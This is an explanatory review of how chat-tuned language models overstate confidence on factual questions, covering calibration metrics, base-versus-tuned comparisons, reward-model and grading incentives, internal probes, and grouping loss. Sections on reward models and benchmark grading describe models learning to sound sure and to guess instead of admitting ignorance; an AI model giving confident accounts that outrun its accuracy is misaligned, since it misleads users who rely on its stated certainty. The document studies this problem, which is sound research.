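# Overconfidence of chat-tuned language models on factual questions, and how it varies across groups of questions

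## What it means for a chat model to be overconfident, and how it is measured

A language model is overconfident when its average confidence in its answers is higher than the share of those answers that are correct. Confidence here is a number from 0 to 1 that researchers treat as the model's probability of being correct on a given question. They mostly study overconfidence with short factual questions, such as those about a birth date or the composer of a song, because the answers are easy to check in a reference work. Psychologists have measured overconfidence in people for decades, using much the same calculations.

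Suppose a user asks a chat model when Albert Einstein was born, and the model answers 14 January 1879 with 90% confidence. The true date is 14 March. The wrong date comes from a mock-up of a chat reply in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2024), which marks the sentences a reader should distrust. One answer can't show whether the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches the share of answers it gets right at that confidence. Even a perfectly calibrated model gets one in ten of its 90% answers wrong, and this could be one of them. Out of a hundred answers at 90% confidence, a calibrated model would get about ninety right, give or take three or so. If the model gets only sixty right, bad luck is not a plausible explanation, and the model is overconfident on those questions.

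Developers build chat models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns the patterns of language from a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Developers then train it to follow instructions and hold a conversation, usually with example replies and with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between replies to guide the training. The result is a chat-tuned model, which many papers call "instruction-tuned". It normally receives its input in a chat template, a fixed layout of markers that separates the user's turns from the assistant's. The second stage tends to raise accuracy and worsen calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found both effects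 in all six pairs of models it compared.

### Three ways to get a confidence

The easiest method is to ask the model how confident it is, which gives a stated confidence. Chen and colleagues borrowed a widely used prompt that asks for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". Some researchers ask for a percentage and others for a phrase. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues offered seven phrases, from "very low" to "very high", and assigned them evenly spaced values between 0 and 1. The method needs a single reply and no access to the model's internals, so it works with any commercial chatbot.

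A model's stated confidence is generated text, and nothing forces it to behave like a probability. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) examined four models on five datasets and found that they stated confidence in multiples of five, mostly between 80% and 100%, perhaps in imitation of how people write. Small chat-tuned models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time whether they are right or wrong, according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026). Confidence in the four options of a multiple-choice question should sum to 100%, since only one can be right. But when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each option in turn as the model's own answer and asked for its confidence, the four figures summed on average to between 198% and 315%, depending on how they asked.

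Consistency-based methods estimate confidence without asking the model to state it. The researcher asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in how it picks its words, and measures how far the answers agree. Like the first method, this needs only the model's text, but it takes ten or fifty replies instead of one. In the simplest version, confidence is the share of replies that give the most common answer. For longer replies, Chen and colleagues used SelfCheckGPT, in which a second, smaller model estimates how likely each repeated reply is to contradict a sentence of the first one. The confidence is 1 minus the average of those estimates. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, drew ten replies to each four-option medical question and computed the entropy of the answers, a measure of how widely they spread. They divided it by its largest possible value and subtracted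 the result from 1. These methods can give different values for the same replies. If eight out of ten replies to a four-option question say A and two say B, the simple share gives 0.80 and the entropy formula gives 0.64.

Asking a model the same question several times exposes some guesses. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, and such disagreement gives a low confidence score. The method fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs with fifty replies per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and in 48% of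 those its majority answer was wrong. A shared misconception or a habit of favouring one option's position can produce as much agreement as knowledge does. With four options, the most common answer always has at least a quarter of the replies, so this score cannot fall below 25% even when the model is guessing.

The third source is the model's own arithmetic. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Token-probability confidence takes the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. On a multiple-choice question that may be just the probability of the letter "B". For an answer of several tokens, a common choice is the geometric mean, which keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long:

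$$c = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_T)^{1/T}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of the answer's $t$-th token and $T$ is the number of tokens. This takes almost no computation, but it requires access to the token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide. It measures the probability of a particular string of text, so when the same right answer can be written as "Bill Gates" or "William Henry Gates III", the probability is split between the two wordings.

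Whether a model appears overconfident or underconfident also depends on the text before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested 20 combinations of five open chat-tuned models, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and four question sets. It kept each answer fixed and changed only the prompt used when measuring the answer's probability. After the bare question, token-probability confidence averaged 0.149 and was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence, it averaged 0.732 and was above accuracy in all 20.

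(A hybrid known as P(True) shows the model an answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads the probability of the token "true". It is a token probability, though of a verdict on the answer and not of the answer itself.)

The claim that Llama is overconfident is therefore incomplete without the method used to measure confidence and, for token probabilities, the prompt. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tried several methods with Llama-3-70B on expert-level physics questions, of which it got between 35% and 38% right. The average distance between confidence and accuracy was 47 points with stated confidence, 56 points with stated confidence averaged over three sampled replies, and about 26 points with the probability of the first token. All three errors are large, but the last would give a reader a rather different idea of the model than the second.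 The methods differed even more in the tests by Chen and colleagues on people's birth dates. For Mistral-7B, the part of the squared error due to miscalibration was about a hundred times larger with stated confidence than with SelfCheckGPT.

### The calibration curve and three numbers

Whatever the method, the researcher then sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and computes the share of right answers in each bin. Plotting that share against confidence gives the calibration curve. For a calibrated model, the curve follows the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

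Three numbers compress the picture. Write $c_i$ for the confidence of answer $i$, and $y_i$ for its outcome, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The overconfidence gap is average confidence minus the share of right answers:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

A model is overconfident when the gap, its average confidence minus its accuracy, is positive. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026) has an unusually simple example. A model that made predictions from tables of clinical data gave a confidence of 0.937 for every patient and was right for 68.3% of them, a gap of 25.4 points.

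The expected calibration error, or ECE, compares confidence and accuracy bin by bin and averages the distances, with each bin weighted by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ the share of them that are right and $\text{conf}_b$ their average confidence. The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared error of each answer, so that lower is better:

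$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

Now suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 60 right, then gives another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 80 right. Its average confidence is 75% and its accuracy is 70%, so the overconfidence gap is only 5 points. The gap is small because the model is overconfident by 30 points on the first batch and underconfident by 20 on the second, and these errors mostly cancel. The ECE averages the sizes of the errors regardless of direction, so it is 0.25 (half of 0.30 plus half of 0.20). The Brier score is 0.265.

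If the second batch had 40 right answers instead of 80, it would be overconfident by 20 points and the whole set by 25, but the ECE would still be exactly 0.25. The formula uses absolute values, which ignore the direction of the error, so a high ECE alone doesn't prove overconfidence. The overall gap between confidence and accuracy is never larger in size than the ECE. The two are equal in size when every bin errs in the same direction, as with the clinical model, which has one constant confidence value and an ECE of 0.254.

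The ECE alone can hide the direction of miscalibration in real results too. Xu and colleagues also had Llama-3-70B estimate how many of ten questions it could answer, without answering them. On college biology, its accuracy was 90% and the ECE of these estimates was 17 points. When a model is right 90% of the time, overconfidence can contribute at most 10 points to the ECE, so at least 7 of the 17 points must come from underconfidence.

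### Calibration, discrimination and hallucination

A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check. If 70% of a model's answers are right and it gives each one 70% confidence, its gap and ECE are both zero. In the first example, giving all 200 answers 70% confidence would also improve the Brier score from 0.265 to 0.21, but it wouldn't help identify the 60 wrong answers.

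Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The constant 70% confidence scores 0.5. The original two batches score 0.38, which is below chance, because the model was more confident on the batch in which it did worse.

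A confidence score can do well on one of these properties and badly on the other. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, averaged results over eleven models on PopQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. The raw probability of the answer's tokens had an ECE of 0.39, which is poor, and an AUROC of 0.84, which is good. A score computed from the models' internal attention patterns had an ECE of 0.05 and an AUROC of 0.61. Token probability would be useful to someone who has time to check only the least certain fifth of the answers, but it would need correction before a reader could take "80%" to mean 80%. The attention-based score would be accurate on average for that reader, but it would barely separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Stated confidence did badly on both measures, with an ECE of 0.61 and an AUROC of 0.66.

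The Brier score depends on both properties and on how hard the questions are, so it is a decent overall measure but a poor way to identify what is wrong with a model. It also includes the grouping loss, which arises when answers given with equal confidence have different true chances of being right.

Overconfidence is also distinct from hallucination, a term Kalai and colleagues use for a plausible falsehood that a model produces. Hallucination describes a single output, while overconfidence describes the relation between confidence and accuracy over many outputs, so either can occur without much of the other. A model that invents birthdays and gives each a confidence of 5% hallucinates constantly, but it is calibrated if one in twenty happens to be right. A model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 100% confidence rarely hallucinates, but it is overconfident by 5 percentage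 points. The combination is bad for readers, who see a false date given with high confidence. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests encourage it because they award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing always scores at least as well as admitting ignorance.

### Four things that "group" can mean

Groups can differ in ways that overall figures don't show, and studies of these differences use "group" in four easily confused senses.

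In the work of Chen and colleagues, a group is a set of questions about similar subjects. They asked models for people's birth dates, then sorted the answers by the fame or nationality of the person in the question. The prompt gave the person's name but no other information about them or about the user. If a model's confidence is less accurate for Indian subjects than for American ones, the finding therefore concerns what the model has learned about Indian people, not how it treats Indian users.

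Testoni and Calixto added one sentence about the patient to each of 2,364 medical exam questions, for instance that the patient is Catholic or identifies as homosexual. The added sentence was not supposed to affect the diagnosis, so the right answer and the model's confidence should both stay the same.

Questions can also be grouped by who asks them. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before each question and varied the user's education, command of English and country. Their study is relevant to unequal reliability, but they recorded right answers, wrong answers and refusals, not confidence. A drop in accuracy for some users would widen the overconfidence gap if confidence held steady, but their data don't show whether it did.

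Xu and colleagues told the model to play a persona, such as an expert, a layman, or a person of a certain race, gender or age. Its stated confidence changed with the persona, while its accuracy stayed about the same. This may reflect how the model portrays people more than how reliable it is when it answers as itself. Not every role has this effect. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, prompts that began "You are a confident GPT" and "You are a cautious GPT" produced nearly identical distributions of confidence.

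These designs also differ in what they hold constant. Some keep the question the same and add a sentence about a patient, a user's biography or a persona, so any change in the results must come from the addition or from random variation between runs. Others compare different questions, such as those about famous Americans and obscure Indians, and one set may be harder. A larger overconfidence gap on the questions about obscure Indians is still a real error for anyone who relies on those answers, but nationality, fame or difficulty could explain it.

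## Comparing models before and after chat tuning

Chat tuning seems to cause part of the overconfidence, though how much depends on which kind of confidence one measures. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave multiple-choice questions to base models of up to 52 billion parameters and read the probability of each answer's letter. In the largest models, those probabilities came close to the share of right answers, even on TruthfulQA, a question set built around popular misconceptions. OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) included two plots, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, showing that the base model was well calibrated but no longer was after reinforcement learning. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) proposed asking tuned models to state their confidence instead. For ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2, this often cut the ECE by more than half compared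 with token probabilities, once the researchers had also rescaled the scores. However, *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* soon found that stated confidence was mostly far too high as well.

### Six models in base and tuned form

These comparisons tested tuned models only inside the chat template, so either the training or the format could have caused the damage. To separate the two, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, whose developers had released both base and tuned versions. Each model answered questions from MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The base version received a plain prompt, and the tuned version received the same prompt in one run and the chat template in another. Confidence in each option was the probability the model assigned to its letter.

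| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with template | ECE, base | ECE, tuned without template | ECE, tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
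| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, tuning raised the ECE by 13.1 points and accuracy by 3.7, and the template then raised the ECE by another 2.7 points and accuracy by 1.1. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that tuning is the main cause of the miscalibration and that the template makes it worse. This fits Qwen3 and Gemma 3 well, but in Llama 3.1 8B tuning and the template each added about five points to the ECE, and in the 70B version the template added slightly more than tuning did. The total increase in ECE ranged from about 5 points for the larger Llama to 36 for the smaller Gemma.

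These ECE figures cover all four options of every question, including the three the model did not choose, so they are not comparable with ECE from studies that score only the chosen answer. The probabilities of the four letters cannot sum to more than 100%, and one option in four is right, so average confidence across all options cannot exceed the share that are right. The overconfidence gap measured this way therefore cannot be positive. The rising ECE most plausibly reflects probabilities that have become too extreme, too high for the model's preferred option and too low for the others. MMLU is also a limited test of factual overconfidence because it is multiple choice and some of its subjects, such as mathematics, require working things out more than recalling facts.

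Tuned models also lose calibration on open questions. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured consistency-based confidence, using a second model to shorten each answer so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same. Across models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and four sets of questions, base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but tuned models were not. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the one trained on preferences between replies was clearly miscalibrated, while the base version and the one trained only on example replies did better. This suggests that preference training was the harmful step, at least in that model.

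Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked each version to state its confidence in every option separately, and here even the base models were poorly calibrated. When the models gave percentages, the average ECE was 0.39 for the base models, 0.55 after tuning and 0.61 with the template added. When they used phrases such as "somewhat high", it rose from 0.34 to 0.45 to 0.50. Tuning increased the error, but most of it was already present in the base models. P(True), the probability of the word "true" when the model judges an answer, behaved more like the letter probabilities, with ECE rising from 0.10 to 0.27 to 0.29. The template slightly raised the average P(True) error but lowered it in the smaller Llama and both Qwen models.

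Base models are therefore well calibrated in their token probabilities and in how often their repeated answers agree, but not in what they write when asked how sure they are.

Unlike the other comparisons, *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) found that calibration improved on more question sets than it worsened on. It tested models that answer questions about images, before and after fine-tuning. One limitation weakens this counter-evidence: LLaVA, one of the models tested, starts from a language model that had already gone through chat tuning, so its "before" version is not a base model in the usual sense.

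### The same answer as the model's own or the user's

Kadavath and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a model may be overconfident about its own answers. They could not isolate the effect, because model-written and human-written answers also differ in how hard they are to judge. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues kept the answer identical and changed who appeared to have given it. In one version, the user asks the question, the assistant's reply gives the answer, and the user then asks how confident the assistant is. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the answer. They tested each of the four answer options in both versions.

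When the answer appeared as the model's own, average confidence was higher by 15.8 points with P(True), 18.1 with percentages and 26.8 with phrases, and the ECE was higher by 9.8, 17.9 and 26.1 points. The effect varied widely between models. With phrases, it was 46 points in Qwen3 30B and 2.5 in Llama 3.1 70B. It also appeared outside multiple choice, on school mathematics problems, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without the options, where the average difference in confidence ranged from 7.5 to 19.6 points depending on the task and the method. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the effect too, with differences of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points on MMLU.

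This is surprising because chat models are prone to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists sycophancy among the ways that tuning distorts confidence, and if it dominated here, the user's answers would have received the higher confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose that an answer's position in the assistant's turn raises the model's confidence in it by serving as evidence, since a model normally writes the answer it finds most probable. That inference would be fair if the model had chosen the answer, but in this test the researchers had put it there, and it was wrong three times out of four.

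(The two versions are not quite identical apart from the answer's position. In the prompts for percentages and phrases, the wording also changes from "your answer" to "the answer", and this could account for some of the difference.)

The finding suggests a fix that requires no retraining and no access to the model's internals. The user lets the model answer as usual, then pastes the question and answer into a new message and asks how likely the answer is to be right. In the MMLU tests, this lowered the average ECE for phrases from 0.50 to 0.24, which is better than the base models' 0.34. For percentages, it fell from 0.61 to 0.43. For P(True), it fell from 0.29 to 0.19, which is still about twice the base models' figure.

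Changing the format removes a good deal of excess confidence, but the resulting confidence is, on average, at best about as accurate as giving every option 25% regardless of the question. On a four-option test, that baseline has a Brier score of 0.188 (lower is better). After the format change, the average score was 0.181 for phrases, 0.208 for P(True) and a much worse 0.352 for percentages.

### Why training on text favours calibration

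Base models are calibrated even though nobody trains them for it, and chat tuning might break this calibration. Pretraining adjusts a model to lower its cross-entropy loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose that on some class of questions a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer, and that answer is right 60% of the time. If we count only right and wrong as outcomes, its average loss is about 0.696. Lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining will usually make such easy improvements, so a base model should end up calibrated wherever the correction is easy to learn.

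Kalai and colleagues give a short derivation of a related point. Take all the texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability, multiply their probabilities by a factor $s$, and rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. Call the result $\hat{p}_s$ and its loss $\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}_s)$. Then

$$\delta = \left|\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}_s)\right|_{s=1}$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability the model gives those texts and how often they really occur. If $\delta$ is not zero, some small change in $s$ lowers the loss, which means that training has not yet reached even a local minimum. This establishes calibration at a single threshold only, a much weaker property than a low ECE.

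The argument by Nakkiran and colleagues holds only if a model's internal state predicts fairly well, before the model starts writing, which answer it will give. A model writes one token at a time, so to shift probability away from "Paris" it must start adjusting at the first word, before the phrasing is fixed. Such an early prediction is plausible for a one-word answer, but much less plausible when the model first reasons step by step, because the answer depends on reasoning it has not written yet. Consistent with this, base models that reasoned before answering lost their calibration in the experiments.

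Chat tuning replaces the pretraining loss, which pushed the model's probabilities towards calibration, with other objectives. This explains why calibration can drift after tuning, but not why the drift should be towards overconfidence. Researchers have proposed several more specific causes for that.

### Reward models that prefer confident replies

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use people's choices between two replies to train a reward model, which gives each reply a score $R$. For a prompt $x$, a chosen reply $y_c$ and a rejected reply $y_r$, the loss is

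$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\bigl(R(x, y_c) - R(x, y_r)\bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A training algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the chat model so that its replies score highly. The formula contains people's preferences and has no separate term for truth. If the reward model gives extra points for sounding sure, the chat model will learn to sound sure.

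*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reward models prefer confident replies. The study added a confidence score to two copies of the same reply, from 7 to 10 on one and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, even when people had rejected the reply. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), which tested ordinary wording instead of confidence scores, a reward model from the OpenAssistant project gave plain statements a score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. That model penalized hedging but didn't reward emphasis, so the apparent preference for confident replies may be a preference for replies without qualifications.

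It is harder to establish whether this bias produces the overconfidence of finished chat models. Leng and colleagues compared models trained only on example replies with versions that had also gone through preference training. On a set of commonsense questions, the models trained only on examples spread their stated confidence more widely, while the preference-trained versions mostly gave scores near the top of the scale. Leng and colleagues also report that PPO worsens calibration, but in their own Llama3-8B results, the calibration error (ECE) was lower after PPO in nine of twelve comparisons across six question sets and two prompt styles.

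The mathematics problems suggest why. With step-by-step reasoning, the version trained only on examples got 55% of them right and had an ECE of 0.44. After PPO it got 74% right and had an ECE of 0.26. Both ECE values are close to the share of wrong answers, as one would expect from a model that reports nearly 100% almost every time. PPO made the model more accurate and left its confidence at the ceiling, where it had been before any reward model was involved. (The example replies may themselves have come from other chat models, in which case the habit could have arrived second-hand.)

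The same experiments include a better test of the reward model's role. Ordinary PPO used prompts that never asked for a confidence, so the reward model had no stated confidence to score. In another run, Leng and colleagues kept the biased reward model but asked for a confidence in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. The ECE of Llama3-8B was higher than under ordinary PPO in nine of twelve cases. On the commonsense questions, answered directly, it rose from 0.17 to 0.22. When they retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on chosen replies and low confidence on rejected ones, the ECE fell to 0.12 with no loss of accuracy. Changing the reward therefore changes the stated confidence. But the AUROC after this correction was only 0.56, so the model's confidence was lower but not much better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

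### Preference training that concentrates probability

A second account concerns the probabilities themselves. Suppose that 70 out of 100 people prefer one reply to another. A model that reflected their views would split its probability between the two replies in the proportion 70 to 30. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that preference training overshoots:

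$$\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x) + \pi(y_l \mid x)} > P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$$

The left side is the share of probability the model $\pi$ gives to the preferred reply $y_w$ over the other reply $y_l$. The right side is the share of people who prefer $y_w$. One likely reason is that each training pair usually records a single judgement, and the loss keeps falling as the model moves further towards the favoured reply. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse. They suggest it extends to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not it is right.

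They tested four tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and scored only the chosen answer. One model was tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback and the other three with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the same kind of preference pairs without a separate reward model. The expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.14 to 0.20, and the calibration plots show overconfidence.

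If tuning only sharpens the probabilities, flattening them should restore calibration. Kadavath and colleagues had tried this on a tuned version of their own model by raising the temperature, a number that divides the log-probabilities before the model converts them back into probabilities. A temperature of 2.5 turns a 99% to 1% split between two options into about 86% to 14%, and the order of the options stays the same. That one setting largely repaired calibration on three tests. Xiao and colleagues got a smaller benefit from fitting a temperature to each of their models, which lowered the ECE by between 42% and 60%. Uniform sharpening therefore accounts for a large part of the error but not all of it. A short round of further training on 3,000 questions with their answers lowered the ECE further, to between 0.02 and 0.07.

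The evidence for concentration is fairly good as a description of what happens to the letter probabilities, but weaker as a general law. Xiao and colleagues describe the problem as universal, yet they chose these four models partly for their poor calibration. They left out Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B, whose place in the training pipeline was unclear to them and which showed "decent calibration performance". In their main results, they also show that models are miscalibrated at the end of training, but do not directly measure the collapse in preferences that is supposed to cause it. Since the tests use only multiple choice, they provide little evidence about stated confidence.

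### Grading that makes guessing pay

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These tests reward guessing, so developers who tune a model to do well on them will tend to produce one that guesses.

They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. If a model has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is $p - 9(1-p)$, which is positive only if $p$ is above 0.9. Several school and university entrance exams have used penalties of this kind.

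Kalai and colleagues make a sound argument about incentives, but they did not test it by training one model under ordinary grading and another under the new rule, then comparing the models' confidence. The argument also explains guessing better than inflated confidence, because a test that counts only right answers gives the same mark to a model that guesses and reports 20% confidence as to one that guesses and reports 99%. Such grading doesn't penalize overconfidence, but something else must push reported confidence up. One possible cause is that reward models give hedged answers lower scores.

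### What happens inside the model

Two studies from 2026 looked for the source of stated confidence in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, worked with base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They had each model answer every question 50 times and recorded the share of correct answers. Then they fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations, to predict that share. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy, even though the prompt had not mentioned confidence. The activations therefore contain a decent estimate of whether the model will get a question right.

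A similar probe could predict the confidence that the model would state. Each probe defines a direction in the space of activations, and the two directions barely overlap. Their cosine similarity (1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles) stayed below 0.04 at every layer. The activations contain information about accuracy, but stated confidence mostly varies with something else. Miao and Ungar describe this as a failure to read out a signal rather than a lack of knowledge.

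They then steered the models, changing stated confidence by adding a multiple of a fixed vector to the activations. The vector was the average difference between activations when the model stated high confidence and when it stated low confidence. A vector computed from the base version also worked on the tuned one, so tuning had not erased the internal direction that controls stated confidence. Tuned Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence was 87.8% without steering and ranged from 11.4% to 95.8% with this vector. When they used the accuracy probe to decide how far to steer on each question, the ECE on mathematics problems fell from 36 points to 11 for Qwen, from 35 to 3 for Mistral and from 15 to 4 for Llama.

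Miao and Ungar also report that confidence matches accuracy less well when the model must give an answer and a confidence in the same reply. When the model only rated its confidence, the directions for confidence and accuracy had a similarity of up to +0.26. When it also had to answer, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, so that higher stated confidence went with lower accuracy. They attribute this to interference from reasoning. However, their combined prompt asked for the confidence before the solution, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, when the model had not yet written any reasoning. The interference would therefore have to come from preparing for two tasks at once.

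This leaves the effect of reasoning on confidence rather unsettled. In experiments by Leng and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning cut the ECE of Llama3-8B on mathematics problems from 0.86 to 0.44 before PPO. But accuracy also rose from 12% to 55%, which would by itself explain most of the improvement, since an overconfident model's ECE can fall when it answers more questions correctly, even if its confidence stays the same.

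Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, tried to locate the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They used tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which answered a question and then rated their confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. For each confident mistake, the researchers replaced the wrong answer with the right one and traced how the model's internal computation changed. They focused on cases where the swap lowered the model's confidence. A small set of components in the middle and later layers accounted for most of the effect. Cutting 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections between components removed 74% to 79% of the model's internal preference for high scores over low ones. Largely the same components mattered across three sets of questions.

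Editing ten of those components while the model rated its answers lowered the ECE on PopQA from 0.49 to 0.11 in Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 in Llama, with smaller improvements on MMLU. Some of the apparent improvement comes from making confidence more uniform. In Llama, overwriting the components entirely gave an ECE of 0.018 and a Brier score of 0.161, while a milder edit gave a worse ECE of 0.063 but a better Brier score of 0.146. The answers were the same in both cases, so the stronger edit must have discarded some information about which ones were right.

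Zhao and colleagues suggest that tuning may strengthen these components, but they did not examine any base models. Miao and Ungar found that the separation between accuracy and stated confidence already exists in base models. This makes it more likely that tuning raised stated confidence in models where it was already a poor guide to accuracy.

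## How a good average can hide large errors in groups of questions

Correcting a model's average overconfidence can leave large errors in its confidence on particular kinds of question. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of questions about famous and obscure people and gives every answer 90% confidence. It gets 90% of the questions about famous people right, but only 50% of those about obscure people. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so it is overconfident by 20 points on average. If a developer lowered its confidence to 70% on every answer, the overall gap and the ECE would both be zero. But the model would still be overconfident by 20 points about obscure people, down from 40, and it would now be underconfident by 20 points about famous people, where its confidence had matched its accuracy.

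Some real models show this pattern. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) examined twelve language models on four benchmarks. Some combinations of model and benchmark had distinct regions of overconfidence and underconfidence, while others had much the same bias throughout.

### Splitting the Brier score into three losses

The Brier score reflects both the error in the average and the differences between groups. Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, showed how to separate them. As before, $c$ is the confidence of an answer and $y$ its outcome (1 or 0). Let $a$ be the share of right answers among all answers with the same confidence, and let $q$ be the true chance of a right answer to this particular question. The error of a single answer is then a sum of three differences:

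$$c - y = (c - a) + (a - q) + (q - y)$$

Squaring the sum gives three squares and three cross products, but the cross products average out to zero. Among answers with the same confidence, $c - a$ is constant and $q$ averages to $a$, so the product of $c - a$ and $a - q$ averages to zero. For any one question, $y$ averages to $q$, which removes both products that contain $q - y$. Writing $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over all answers, this leaves

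$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(c-y)^2]}_{\text{Brier score}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(c-a)^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(a-q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(q-y)^2]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

Calibration loss is the average squared difference between each confidence level and the accuracy of the answers given at that level. Grouping loss is the variance in the true chance of being right among answers with the same confidence. Irreducible loss would remain even if every confidence equalled the true chance, because nobody can predict whether an answer with a 50% chance of being right will be right.

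In the example, the calibration loss at 90% confidence is $(0.9 - 0.7)^2 = 0.04$. Each group's accuracy is 0.2 away from the average of 0.7, so the grouping loss is also $0.2^2 = 0.04$. The irreducible loss is the average of $q(1-q)$. Since $q(1-q)$ is 0.09 for famous people and 0.25 for obscure ones, the irreducible loss is 0.17. The table shows how these losses change with the model's reported confidence.

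| Confidence, famous people | Confidence, obscure people | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

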